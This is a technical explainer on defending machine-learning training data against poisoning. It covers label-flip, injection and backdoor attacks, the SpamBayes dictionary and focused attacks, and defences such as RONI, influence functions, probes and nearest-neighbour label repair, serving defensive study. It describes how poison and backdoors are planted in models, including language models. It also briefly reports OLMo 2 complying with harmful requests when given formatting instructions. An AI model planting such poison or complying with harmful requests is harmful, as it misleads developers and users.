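# Checking Training Data for Poisoning: Outlier Detection, Skew Tests and Contributor Limits

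## How bad data gets into training sets, and what a check can catch

Data poisoning means deliberately changing or adding to training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. A machine-learning model learns its rules from examples rather than getting them from a programmer. A spam filter learns from mail that people have sorted, an image classifier from captioned pictures, and a language model largely from web pages. Anyone who supplies examples can therefore influence the rules. The company training the model doesn't know many of these suppliers, and a few of them want the model to misbehave.

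*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006. It targeted a program that wrote signatures for computer worms, and an attack on spam filters followed in 2008. The taxonomy describes poisoning as hard to mount outside the laboratory, because the attacker needs some control over training, but it lists real cases. In 2016, Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay, which learned from conversations on Twitter, less than a day after releasing it. Spammers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's filter. Someone fed doctored samples of ransomware to VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files. In all three cases, the model kept learning from new data after its release.

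Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) sound more alarmed in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*. They cite a survey in which poisoning was industry's largest concern about deploying machine learning, and cases such as extremists tagging pictures of wheeled portable ovens as Jewish baby strollers to corrupt Google's image search. The two accounts are compatible because the survey measured concern rather than the number of attacks. Neither a survey of concerns nor a count of attacks would include poisoning that nobody noticed.

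### One file's way into a model

A program file that someone uploads to a scanning service like VirusTotal may become a training example for a malware classifier.

During collection, an outsider can choose what a file contains and how many variants of it to send, because the service is designed to accept files from anyone. The VirusTotal attacker sent samples that were similar but not identical, which caused the service to misclassify that ransomware family.

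Labels are harder for an uploader to influence, because antivirus signatures or some other external method decide whether the file counts as malicious. Indirect influence may be enough, however. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), a guide for Microsoft's own security reviews, gives the example of an attacker who submits a legitimate antivirus product as malware, so that classifiers learn to block it on customers' machines. In other pipelines outsiders do the labelling themselves, as when a crowd worker tags pictures for pay or a user presses a "not spam" button.

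Stored data is mostly at risk from insiders and intruders, but some large public image datasets have another weakness because they store only lists of web addresses instead of the pictures themselves. When the owner of a listed domain lets it lapse, anyone can buy it and put a different picture at the old address. Buying enough domains to poison a dataset effectively often costs about $1,000, and in some cases as little as $60, according to an information sheet that the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) issued jointly with the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and their British and New Zealand counterparts. To prevent this, the curator can compute a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint, from each picture and publish it with the list. Whoever downloads a picture computes the hash again and discards the picture if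 the hashes don't match. This check catches pictures that were changed after they were listed, but not pictures that were already bad when they were listed.

The next step is selection, in which the developer removes duplicates and junk and decides what to keep. Outsiders take no part in this step, but their data has to survive it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) points out that earlier work did not analyse how much poisoned content gets through the processing and quality filters of a modern language-model pipeline. The paper introduces a method, HALFLIFE, that follows injected content through crawling, text extraction and filtering to see whether it reaches the training data. This gap matters to defenders because ordinary quality filters, though not built for security, may already remove some of the poison. If they do, an experiment that places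 bad examples directly in the training set will overstate the danger.

Outsiders can't interfere with training itself unless the developer hands it to a third party or starts from a model of doubtful origin. In those cases, inspecting one's own data doesn't help much. After release, outsiders can query the model, see what it gets wrong and send more data. If the developer retrains on data collected in use, what they send can enter the next training set.

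A language model goes through this pipeline more than once, first for pretraining on enormous quantities of text and then for fine-tuning on much smaller sets of instructions and human preferences. According to *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), anyone who can publish on the web can try to reach pretraining data, while attacks on later stages assume access that an arbitrary web user lacks. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes, however, that organizations typically collect instruction data from crowd workers or open-source communities and have trouble vetting it. Whether an outsider can reach fine-tuning data therefore depends on who writes it. A community project accepts contributions from outsiders, while a company can avoid that route by paying a known staff to write the data.

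### Label flips, injected examples and backdoors

An attacker can poison a dataset in two basic ways. A label-flip attack changes only the labels of existing examples, for instance from "spam" to "not spam". An injection attack adds new examples that the attacker has written or chosen. Cinà and colleagues write the clean set the developer wants to train on as D, and the set the developer actually trains on as D′ = D ∪ Dₚ, where Dₚ holds the poison. A perfect check would recover D from D′ without being told which examples are poison.

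A backdoor is a result of poisoning in which the model learns a behaviour that it shows only when a chosen trigger is present in the input. The trigger might be a small patch in the corner of a photograph or an unusual phrase in a text. An attacker can plant a backdoor by injecting examples or altering existing ones, with or without flipping labels. In clean-label attacks, every label is correct and the content of the examples causes the harm. These attacks typically need more poisoned examples to work, but they suit an attacker who cannot choose the label, like the uploader of the program file.

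Attacks also differ in how much of the model's behavior they try to damage, and this difference probably matters more to a defender. Some aim to make the model useless by lowering its accuracy across the board. Crude label flipping can do this, but it may require a large share of the data, and the damage then shows up in the developer's routine accuracy figures. Other attacks target chosen cases, such as one sender, one product or one family of malware. If a test set holds 10,000 files and the attacker cares about only one, a successful attack changes measured accuracy by just 0.01 percentage points. Vassilev and colleagues call targeted poisoning notoriously hard to defend against, and they cite an impossibility result for attacks on whole subgroups of the data. Microsoft's guide rates targeted poisoning "critical" and indiscriminate poisoning only "important", which seems correct.

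Most wrong labels are accidents. Annotators get tired, sensors fail, and duplicates get in. A single flipped label looks the same whether it was malicious or careless, and removing it helps either way. Across many labels, the patterns differ. Honest mistakes tend to be scattered or concentrated in cases that everyone finds hard, while an attacker's errors push the model in one direction. Suppose that 1,000 of the 100,000 labels in a spam filter's training set are wrong. If the errors are spread over many kinds of mail, they make the filter slightly less accurate, but if all 1,000 mark genuine messages from one bank as spam, the filter learns to block the bank. A developer can just correct an honest mistake, but a malicious one is a reason to check everything else from the same source.

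Data also changes without anyone making a mistake, as vocabulary, products and users change. This is called drift. The joint information sheet gives a rule of thumb that slow, gradual change is more likely to be drift, while abrupt, dramatic change is more likely to be an attack. The rule is a sensible starting point for an inquiry but can't settle it, because a patient attacker also produces gradual change. Attackers can also exploit the retraining done to keep up with drift. Operators of industrial plants retrain their intrusion detectors on recent sensor readings for this reason, and Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker can imitate corrupted sensors during that period so that the detector later ignores the real attack.

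Khaddaj and colleagues, whose work the NIST taxonomy summarizes, showed that a defender cannot distinguish a backdoor from a naturally occurring feature of the data without assuming something about the attack. Their detection method assumes that the backdoor is the strongest feature present. Other methods make different assumptions, and an attacker who violates a method's assumption has a good chance of evading detection.

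### What each kind of check has to know

*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) groups defences against poisoning by whether they act before, during or after training. Data checks happen before training. When a developer uses them to remove or relabel suspect examples, the process is called data sanitization. The types of check differ mainly in the information they need.

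Outlier detection flags an example if it lies far from the others by some measure of distance. This requires knowing what normal examples look like, which often has to be learned from the same data that the attacker may have touched. A label check compares an example's label with the labels of similar examples, so most of those labels need to be right. A skew test compares a whole batch with a reference, such as the previous day's data, to see whether the distribution has moved. It requires a trustworthy reference and some idea of how much the data normally varies from day to day.

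A contributor limit caps or discounts what one account, address or source may add to the training set. It needs identities that are hard to acquire in large numbers, because one person can evade it by operating many false or hijacked ones, which is called a Sybil attack. The most direct check measures an example's effect on the model. In one version, Reject on Negative Impact, the defender trains with and without the example and discards it if including it lowers accuracy. This requires a trusted set, which is a small, carefully checked collection used to measure accuracy, and a lot of computing if there are many examples. Moderation puts people or simple automatic rules between a contribution and its use, and it needs enough time for somebody to notice the problem before the developer copies the data.

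Each of these checks misses some bad data because of what it measures. If an outlier detector measures only the text, an ordinary email with a flipped label won't stand out. A clean-label example passes the label check. A few dozen bad documents in a batch of a million will hardly change any statistic that a skew test is likely to track.

### Counting false alarms

Three numbers describe how well a check works, and people often confuse them:

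- Detection rate: of all the poisoned examples, the share that the check flags.
- False positive rate: of all the clean examples, the share that the check wrongly flags.
- Precision: of all the examples that the check flags, the share that really are poisoned.

In experiments, 250 poisoned documents have been enough to plant a simple backdoor in a language model. Suppose a developer has 10 million documents, including 250 poisoned ones, and a detector that catches 90% of the poisoned documents and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones.

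| | Flagged | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 225 | 25 | 250 |
| Clean | about 99,998 | about 9,899,752 | 9,999,750 |
| All | about 100,223 | about 9,899,777 | 10,000,000 |

Precision is 225 divided by 100,223, or about 0.22%, so the flagged pile contains about 444 clean documents for each poisoned one. Before the detector ran, there were about 40,000 clean documents for each poisoned one. The detector improved the odds by a factor of 90, which is its detection rate divided by its false positive rate (0.90/0.01). Precision is still low because poisoned documents were so rare to begin with.

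Reviewing the flagged documents by hand is impractical. At a minute per document, one person would need about 1,670 hours, most of a working year, to find the 225 poisoned ones, and might not recognize them. A reviewer who spots every poisoned document but also wrongly rejects one clean document in a hundred will discard about 1,000 good ones. Ten million documents is also a small corpus for a language model. With a billion documents and the same error rates, the detector would flag about 10 million, which would take one person more than 80 working years to read. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) also concludes that scale makes exhaustive manual auditing infeasible. For even half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, the detector in the example would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 44,000.

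If flagged documents are deleted automatically, nobody has to read them. The developer loses 1% of the clean documents, and if that 1% is a fair sample of the rest, the loss will barely affect the model. But false alarms are rarely a fair sample. The same survey warns that aggressive filtering can remove minority dialects and specialized technical content, which detectors find unusual for reasons unrelated to poisoning. If a dialect accounts for 50,000 of the 10 million documents and half of the false alarms fall on it, it disappears from the corpus, even though the overall loss is still only 1%. Before deleting anything, a developer should therefore look at a sample of the flagged documents to learn what sort of clean material they include. When the flagged items are people, such as contributors or voters, a 1% error rate is harder to accept, and they need some way to appeal.

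The 25 remaining documents matter only if they are enough for the attack to work. If the attack needs 250, the detector has stopped this attempt. An attacker who placed ten times as many documents would still get 250 past the detector, so the check multiplies the number of documents the attacker must place by ten. That helps a lot if documents are hard to place but little if placing them is easy, which is one reason to combine detection with limits on contributors.

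The same detector is far more precise when poison is common. If 20,000 of 100,000 crowd labels are malicious, it flags 18,000 bad labels and only 800 good ones, a precision of about 96%. It would then make sense for a person to review the flagged labels. Vassilev and colleagues report a related pattern for backdoors, where sanitization works better when the attacker controls a fairly large fraction of the data and worse when the attack is stealthy. A detector's published precision is therefore a poor guide to its value elsewhere unless the test data contained a realistic share of poison.

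### What official guidance asks for

Microsoft's 2019 guide by Marshall and colleagues tells the company's engineers to assume that their training data and its provider are both compromised. It calls poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning of its time, citing the lack of standard ways to detect and counter it. Much of the guide consists of questions for a security review, beginning with "If your data is poisoned or tampered with, how would you know?" Others cover who can contribute data, whether the team could trace a bad example to where it entered, and whether it could restore an earlier version of the model. The guide's countermeasures include sanitization, Reject on Negative Impact, and daily measurements of the data's distribution.

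In the joint sheet of May 2025, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise developers to run anomaly detection before training, to sanitize the data again before every training or fine-tuning run, and to keep a signed, append-only record of where data came from and who changed it. For web-crawled data, which no curator vouches for, they suggest relying on consensus, such as trusting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. They call filtering at web scale "a best-effort endeavor" and say it is impractical to prescribe precise methods for it. They say an organization without the resources to check web-crawled data should not use it until some trust infrastructure exists.

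NIST's 2025 taxonomy is voluntary guidance, useful mainly for its common vocabulary and the limitations it lists for each defence. It suggests access controls, sanitization and validation, and provenance records to defend against targeted poisoning. It expressly does not define an acceptable level of risk, because that depends on the application.

The European Union has a binding requirement to guard against data poisoning, but it does not yet apply. Article 15(5) of the AI Act (European Commission, *Article 15*) requires that high-risk AI systems include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks that try to manipulate the training data. It does not specify a detection rate or a method. The requirement was due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for recruitment, credit assessment or law enforcement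 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for those systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

The amendment left the wording of Article 15 unchanged but added another way to satisfy it. A high-risk system will count as complying with Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it also falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of digital products, and meets the conditions in Article 12(1) of that act. An ordinary spam filter or a public leaderboard of chatbots would normally not be high-risk, so the checks remain at the operator's discretion.

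## SpamBayes: testing what each new example does to the filter

SpamBayes is a free spam filter that learns entirely from mail its users have sorted. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, used it to show how few bad messages can ruin such a filter. They also proposed a defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI). They chose SpamBayes because it relied on machine learning alone and had been downloaded more than 700,000 times. According to *Availability Attack Case Study* (2019), a book chapter on the same work, BogoFilter, the Thunderbird mail program and SpamAssassin use the same learning algorithm. The results may not carry over in full to SpamAssassin, since it combines the learned score with other tests.

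In the experiment, an organization filters mail for many users and retrains regularly on everything they receive. The attacker can write any message body but has little control over the headers, and every attack email enters the training set labelled as spam. This is a clean-label injection attack because the messages really are spam.

### How the filter scores a word

SpamBayes splits each email into tokens, which are mostly words. For each token w, it computes a raw spam score from four counts:

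P(w) = N_H × N_S(w) / [N_H × N_S(w) + N_S × N_H(w)]

N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and good emails in the training set, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are how many of each contain the word w. A word scores 0 if it has appeared only in good emails and 1 if it has appeared only in spam.

In a training set of 5,000 spam and 5,000 good emails, a word that occurs in 10 good emails and no spam has a raw score of 0. If an attacker adds 101 spam emails that all contain the word, its score rises to 5,000 × 101 / (5,000 × 101 + 5,101 × 10), or about 0.91. Adding 1% to the training set has turned a sign of good mail into a strong sign of spam. The scores of common words change much less. A word that occurs in 2,000 good emails and 1,000 spam emails goes from 0.33 to 0.35 if the 101 added emails also contain it.

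A word that the filter has seen only once or twice shouldn't count for much, so SpamBayes pulls each raw score toward a default value x:

f(w) = [s × x + N(w) × P(w)] / [s + N(w)]

Here N(w) is the number of training emails that contain the word, and s sets the strength of the default. With x = 0.5 and s = 1, the score of the word in the example still rises from 0.05 to 0.90, so smoothing gives almost no protection.

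The filter scores a whole message using up to 150 tokens with the most extreme scores, ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines their scores f(w) with Fisher's method, a standard way of pooling independent significance tests. The message score is I = (1 + H − S)/2. For n tokens, H = 1 − χ²₂ₙ(−2 Σ ln f(w)), where χ²₂ₙ is the cumulative chi-square distribution with 2n degrees of freedom, and S is the same expression with 1 − f(w) in place of f(w). H is close to 1 when the token scores are high, and S is close to 1 when they are low. The filter accepts messages that score up to 0.15, treats those above 0.9 as spam, and labels the rest "unsure".

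Suppose a good email contains ten informative words, each scoring 0.05, and an attack raises some of them to 0.9. If it raises three, the message scores 0.10 and still gets through. If it raises five, the message scores 0.40 and the filter labels it unsure. If it raises all ten, the score is almost 1. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know every word of a message to block it.

### Dictionary and focused attacks

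The test messages came from the TREC 2005 spam corpus, a public collection of 92,189 emails built around the mail of the energy company Enron. For the main experiment, the researchers trained the filter on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and tested it on held-out mail in ten rounds.

In a dictionary attack, each attack email contains a very long list of words, so almost any future good email will contain some words that the filter now associates with spam. The attacker hopes the victim will switch off the filter and see all the spam. Nelson and colleagues tried three word lists. One simulated an ideal list containing every possible word, and it quickly made the filter send all good mail to the spam folder. The other two were the 98,568 words of the Aspell English dictionary and the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of Usenet newsgroup posts. With 101 attack emails, or 1% of the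 training set, the Usenet list made the filter misclassify 36% of good mail. It did more damage than the Aspell dictionary because it included slang and misspellings that people use.

The attack emails were few but very long. At 2% of the messages, those built from the Usenet list contained 6.4 times as many tokens as the whole original training set, and those built from Aspell contained 7 times as many. These figures imply that an ordinary email had about 290 tokens, so each attack email was more than 300 times as long. Any check on length would have flagged them. If the filter trained on at most 1,000 words of each message, an attacker would need 90 emails to deliver one copy of the Usenet list and 9,090 to deliver 101 copies, nearly as many emails as in the original training set. Nelson and colleagues did not test such a limit. They expected that attackers could adapt to checks on size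 or word distribution, and chose not to pursue that arms race. They may be right about a determined attacker, but the limit still seems worth having, because it takes the defender almost no effort and multiplies the number of emails the attacker needs by 90.

A length limit does little against the focused attack, which aims at one expected message. In the paper's example, a contractor wants to keep a customer from seeing a competitor's bid, so the contractor sends the customer spam containing words likely to appear in the bid, such as the names of the competing company, its products and its employees. The researchers picked 20 good emails at random as targets and added 300 attack emails to a training set of 5,000. When the attacker guessed 30% of a target's words, the filter changed its verdict on 60% of the targets, to either "unsure" or "spam". In a separate run, the attacker guessed half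 the words, and 100 attack emails caused the filter to misclassify the target 32% of the time. These percentages are rough because there were only 20 targets, but the attack clearly works even when the attacker knows only some of the words in the email.

Both attacks make the filter reject good mail. In *Misleading learners*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2009) added a third attack, which gets spam into the inbox.

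### Reject On Negative Impact

RONI was the Berkeley group's main defence. For each candidate email, the defender does the following:

1. Draw 20 messages at random from the existing mail as a small training set, and another 50 as a validation set.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages and a second on the same 20 plus the candidate.
3. Run both filters on the 50 validation messages and count how many more mistakes the second one makes.
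4. Do this five times with fresh samples and average the results.
5. Reject the candidate if the average damage is significant.

The training set has to be small, because one email has little effect on a large one. In a balanced set of 20 emails, a word found in one good email and no spam has a raw score of 0, and adding one spam email that contains the word raises the score to 0.48. In the 10,000-message example above, adding one such email raises the score only to 0.09.

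The researchers ran the check on 120 ordinary spam emails and on 15 repetitions of each of seven dictionary attacks. On average, each dictionary email reduced the number of good messages the filter correctly accepted by at least 6.8, while no ordinary spam email reduced it by more than 4.4. Any cutoff between those numbers catches every attack email without a false alarm.

The result is clean, but the test was very small. The measure is also noisy: only about half of the 50 validation messages were good, and training on a harmless spam email could reduce the number of those roughly 25 that the filter classified correctly by 4.4. Zero false alarms in 120 trials is compatible with an actual false alarm rate of up to about 2.5%. The candidates included no good mail, although a user's filter has to train on good mail too.

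The group later ran a larger test, with training sets of 100 messages and both good emails and ordinary spam among the candidates. RONI again caught every dictionary email, but it also rejected 2.8% of the good emails and 3.1% of the ordinary spam. In an inbox of 1,000 messages with 10 attack emails, that means discarding about 30 ordinary messages to remove the 10 bad ones. Losing those messages did little harm. Without an attack, RONI lowered the filter's accuracy on good mail from 97% to 95% but raised its accuracy on spam from 80% to 87%, perhaps because training on some ordinary emails makes the filter less accurate. The bigger drawback was that the check made training about a hundred times slower.

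RONI could not tell focused attack emails from ordinary spam. The defender draws the validation set from past mail, but the attack targets a message that hasn't arrived yet. If none of the 50 validation messages mentions the competitor or its products, the filter can learn to block the bid without making any more mistakes on those messages. In the larger test, RONI rejected only 7% of focused attack emails when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the target's words, and 25% when the attacker had guessed them all. The fixed test sets that some companies use to decide whether to release a new model have the same weakness.

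A variant called tRONI checks whether a candidate example causes errors on particular targets. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) points out that the defender must already know what the attacker wants to misclassify. That is a lot to assume in general, but sometimes the defender can make a good guess. For example, a company that depends on competitive bids could include old bids in its validation set.

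Results outside spam filtering have been weaker. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018) tested RONI on regression models, which predict numbers instead of categories. Against poison optimized to do the most damage, RONI did not work consistently and sometimes left the model less accurate than no defence. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) criticizes RONI for needing many samples and for not specifying how to draw the subsets, a choice that can affect both the detection rate and the precision.

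Within weeks, Mason (2008) drew attention to the research in *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, and suggested that RONI might be worth implementing against the untargeted attack. In a reply, Van Gasse (2008) reported already doing something similar by intuition when training a filter by hand.

### Moving the thresholds instead

The group's other defence left the attack emails in the training set and adjusted the cutoffs for "good" and "spam". A dictionary attack raises the scores of both good mail and spam, so good mail may still score lower than spam.

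The defender trains the filter on half of the data, scores the other half and chooses new thresholds from those scores. For each possible threshold t, the defender takes the messages on the wrong side (spam below t and good mail above it) and computes the share that are spam. The defender sets the lower threshold where this share is 5% and the upper one where it is 95%. The researchers also tried 10% and 90%.

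Under this scheme, the filter never classified good mail as spam, and it marked only a moderate amount as unsure. But it marked almost all of the spam as unsure, even when the attack made up just 1% of the mail. Users would have had to sort that mail themselves, so an attacker who wanted people to see spam would have largely succeeded.

### Estimating the effect without retraining

RONI trains extra filters for every candidate, which is practical for a filter that mostly counts words but not for a large neural network. Influence functions, a statistical technique from the 1970s, estimate how removing an example would change a model without retraining it. Koh and Liang adapted them to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017).

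Let θ be the parameters that minimize the average loss, or prediction error, over n training examples. If an example z gets slightly more weight, the best θ shifts by −H⁻¹∇L(z) per unit of added weight. The gradient ∇L(z) is the direction in parameter space in which the loss on z rises fastest. H, the Hessian, is a matrix of second derivatives that measures how strongly the training data as a whole resist a shift in each direction. The influence of z on the loss at a test example t is therefore:

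I(z, t) = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Removing z is the same as changing its weight by −1/n, so the predicted change in the test loss is −I(z, t)/n. If the prediction is negative, the model would do better on t without z.

Koh and Liang found that these predictions closely matched the results of retraining for a simple classifier of handwritten digits. For a small neural network, which violates the formula's assumptions, the predictions still had a correlation of 0.86 with the retraining results over the 100 most influential examples.

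They also applied the method to spam, using 4,147 training emails from another Enron collection. They flipped a random 10% of the labels and ranked each email by its influence on its own loss, which estimates how much worse the model would predict the email's label if that email were left out of training. A simulated reviewer who followed this ranking repaired the labels sooner than one who checked emails at random or started with those the model fitted worst. This method requires no trusted set, but it was tested on random flips, and an attacker may choose flips that reinforce one another.

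Testing emails one at a time can miss an attack made up of many copies. In the earlier example, removing one of the 101 attack emails lowers the word's score only from 0.908 to 0.907, so each one looks harmless, although together they ruin the filter. RONI largely avoids this problem because its training sets are so small. If 1% of the available mail is poisoned, 82% of random 20-message samples contain no attack email, and the candidate's effect shows up clearly. Koh and Liang left the influence of whole groups as an open question.

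Another approach is data valuation. Data Shapley, which *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes alongside influence functions, values each example by how much it adds to the model's performance. It averages this contribution over subsets of the other data of every size, so identical attack emails receive equal values and don't hide each other's effect. RONI is a cruder version that tries five subsets of a single size. Calculating exact Shapley values requires a trained model for every possible subset, which means more than a million models for 20 examples. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) say that both Shapley values and literal leave-one-out retraining require too much computation to be practical, even for small models.

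### Influence scores for language models

Influence functions take less computation but are still hard to apply to large models. For a model with p parameters and n training examples, computing and inverting H exactly takes on the order of np² + p³ operations. With a billion parameters, H has 10¹⁸ entries. Koh and Liang's shortcut computes only the product of H with a vector, without forming H itself, so the work grows in proportion to n and p. Later approximations simplify H further. *TiKMiX* (2025) reports that researchers at Anthropic used one of them, EK-FAC, to apply influence functions to models with 50 billion parameters in 2023, but it calls scoring every example prohibitive in large-scale pretraining. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) estimates that computing the gradients for a whole training set takes about 6 × parameters × tokens operations, roughly as many as training the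 model on that data once.

A simple probe can score examples faster than influence functions. It measures how strongly an example activates a direction inside the model that corresponds to an unwanted trait. In a timing test by Kowal and colleagues, the probe scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, while influence functions took 1,161 seconds, not counting the time needed to approximate H. At those speeds, scoring 10 million documents on the same hardware would take just under 7 days with the probe and about 134 days with influence functions. The probe matched influence functions in many of the group's experiments but sometimes failed completely when the training examples were unlike the situations in which the trait appeared.

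Fine-tuning sets are small enough that cost matters much less. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) studied a fault in OLMo 2, an open language model. The model refused harmful requests but sometimes complied if the user added a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit. This behaviour came accidentally from preference data, in which each example pairs a better answer with a worse one. Some pairs had the harmful answer marked as better. Ranking all 378,341 pairs on one high-end GPU took 128 hours (about $320) with a gradient-based method and 12 hours (about $30) with a probe. When the researchers removed the pairs that the probe ranked highest and retrained the model, the harmful behaviour fell by 63%. Swapping the two answers in those pairs instead reduced it by 78%. This is a good result on real contamination, but it depended on finding the behaviour first.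 The researchers found it by clustering changes in the model's answers and inspecting the clusters. A defender therefore doesn't need to guess the fault in advance, but someone still has to recognize it.

High influence and harmful content are different things. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which it gave harmful answers to about 45% of unrelated test questions. Removing a random fifth of the examples barely changed this rate. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. But training on the low-influence examples alone still produced a misaligned model, so a low score doesn't show that an example is harmless. If poison is recognizable from its content, reading the content is a better way to find it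 than measuring influence. When the researchers mixed good and bad advice, a classifier that read the text ranked a bad example above a good one 99.98% of the time, against 91.7% for influence scores.

A defender can use both. Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, looked for poisoned examples in data used to fine-tune document-summarization models. They used influence to select a small group of suspects, then checked those for signs such as toxic language or summaries that contradicted the source. For models with 400 million parameters, computing the scores took less than an hour on one GPU and required a trusted set of 1,000 clean documents. Of the examples they flagged, 85% to 92% were poisoned. However, the attacker had poisoned 2.5% to 50% of the data, and that share would be much lower if poison were rarer. The approach also depends on effective poison having unusually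 high influence, which is plausible for a small fine-tuning set but less so when the poison consists of many copies that each contribute a little.

There is some doubt about what the scores measure. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small language models with and without the sentences containing a particular fact or grammatical construction, then checked whether influence functions pointed to those sentences. The top-ranked sentences were usually relevant but did not always contain the fact or construction. Even with small models, the researchers scored only a sample of about 5 million sentences because the full corpus would have taken too much computation. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effect of removing data from language models. The scores are therefore more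 useful to a defender for deciding what to inspect first than for deleting examples automatically.

Scoring the data with a small model and applying the scores to a large one would avoid most of the computation. *Small-to-Large Generalization* found support for this approach, because training data affected small and large models in consistent ways. Paulo and colleagues found that one model's scores also helped to filter data for others, but less well than each model's own scores, and that the most influential examples differed between model families and sizes. A developer who relies on a small model's scores should at least retrain the large model once without the flagged examples, to confirm that the unwanted behaviour goes away.

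## Flipped labels: comparing each label with its neighbours

When an attacker changes an email's label from "good" to "spam", the email itself is still ordinary, and thousands of other emails have the same label. Only the combination of text and label is wrong, so a check has to compare the two.

eCampusOntario's *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks*, a chapter of a 2025 textbook, starts from the idea that poisoned examples must differ from the rest of the data, since otherwise they would not influence the model. For a label-flip attack, this holds only if "differ" means having a different label from similar examples. Even then, some flips don't stand out, because honest labels also disagree wherever two classes overlap.

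The damage from flipped labels depends on the model. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) tested the effect of flipping 5% of the labels in MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits. The accuracy of logistic regression, a linear model, fell by 2.4 percentage points, while that of a random forest, which combines many decision trees, fell by 0.6. The best-known experiments on repairing flipped labels used linear classifiers, so other models might have lost less accuracy.

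### The nearest-neighbour rule

In those experiments, Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, proposed correcting suspicious labels instead of deleting the examples. For each training example, the defender does the following:

1. Find the k other examples closest to it.
2. Find the most common label among these neighbours and the share of them that have it.
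3. If this share is at least a threshold η, between 0.5 and 1, give the example that label. Otherwise leave its label alone.

Suppose that the training set has 13 emails, and that the only thing the defender measures is how many sales phrases each contains. Six good emails contain 1 to 6 phrases, and six spam emails contain 13 to 18. A receipt from an online shop, which is also a good email, contains 12. An attacker flips the label of the good email with 3 phrases. With k = 5 and η = 0.6, the rule gives these results:

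| Email | Current label | Five nearest neighbours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 phrases (flipped) | spam | 5 good | becomes good |
| 4 phrases | good | 4 good, 1 spam | stays good |
| 12 phrases (receipt) | good | 5 spam | becomes spam |
| 13 phrases | spam | 4 spam, 1 good | stays spam |

The rule corrects the flipped label but makes the receipt's correct label wrong. All five neighbours disagree with the label in both cases, so no value of η can separate the attack from the unusual receipt.

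The rule does worse if the attacker flips three neighbouring emails, the ones with 2, 3 and 4 phrases. It restores all three, but it also relabels the good emails with 1, 5 and 6 phrases as spam, because each has three flipped emails among its five neighbours. Raising η to 0.8 prevents these errors, but then the rule leaves the three flipped labels in place.

### How well the rule worked

Paudice and colleagues tested the rule on breast tumours (569 examples), handwritten 1s and 7s from MNIST (13,007), and Spambase, a public set of emails (4,100). They trained a linear classifier on 100 examples at a time and averaged the results over ten random splits. Their simulated attacker knew the training data and the learning algorithm, and flipped one label at a time, always choosing the flip that did the most damage.

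With 20% of the labels flipped, the error rate rose to 2.8 times its normal level for tumours, 6.0 times for digits and 4.5 times for spam. With the defence, it stayed close to normal for tumours and spam and was slightly higher for digits. Without an attack, the defence made the classifier slightly worse.

The researchers set η to 0.5. With two classes, the most common label always has at least half of the votes, so the rule replaced every label with the majority vote of its neighbours. Higher thresholds left more flips in place. As expected, consulting more neighbours helped when there were many flips. If an attacker flips a fifth of all labels at random in a region where the true labels agree, most of an example's neighbours have the wrong label 5.8% of the time with five neighbours and 0.4% of the time with 15.

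These conditions favoured the defence in two ways. The researchers chose k using 100 trusted examples that the attacker could not change, and an attacker who maximizes damage tends to flip examples far from the boundary between the classes, where a wrong label is easiest to notice. The researchers left more cautious attackers, and those who coordinate their flips, for future work.

Müller, Roschmann and Böttinger (2021), in *Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks*, later tested the rule on seven small datasets with 10% poison. Their attacker flipped labels and then altered the examples to make them more harmful. They set k to 10 and η to 0.6, and deleted suspects instead of relabelling them. On a set of clothing pictures, the rule made no mistakes. On Spambase, it caught only about half the poison and deleted two honest emails for every poisoned one.

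That is much worse than the 2018 result for spam, but the attacks and the measures both differed. Paudice and colleagues measured the error of the final classifier, and a linear classifier can do well even with many wrong labels, as long as the mistakes fall about equally on both classes. They expected the rule's own mistakes to balance out like this. There is less reason to expect that when one class is much smaller than the other.

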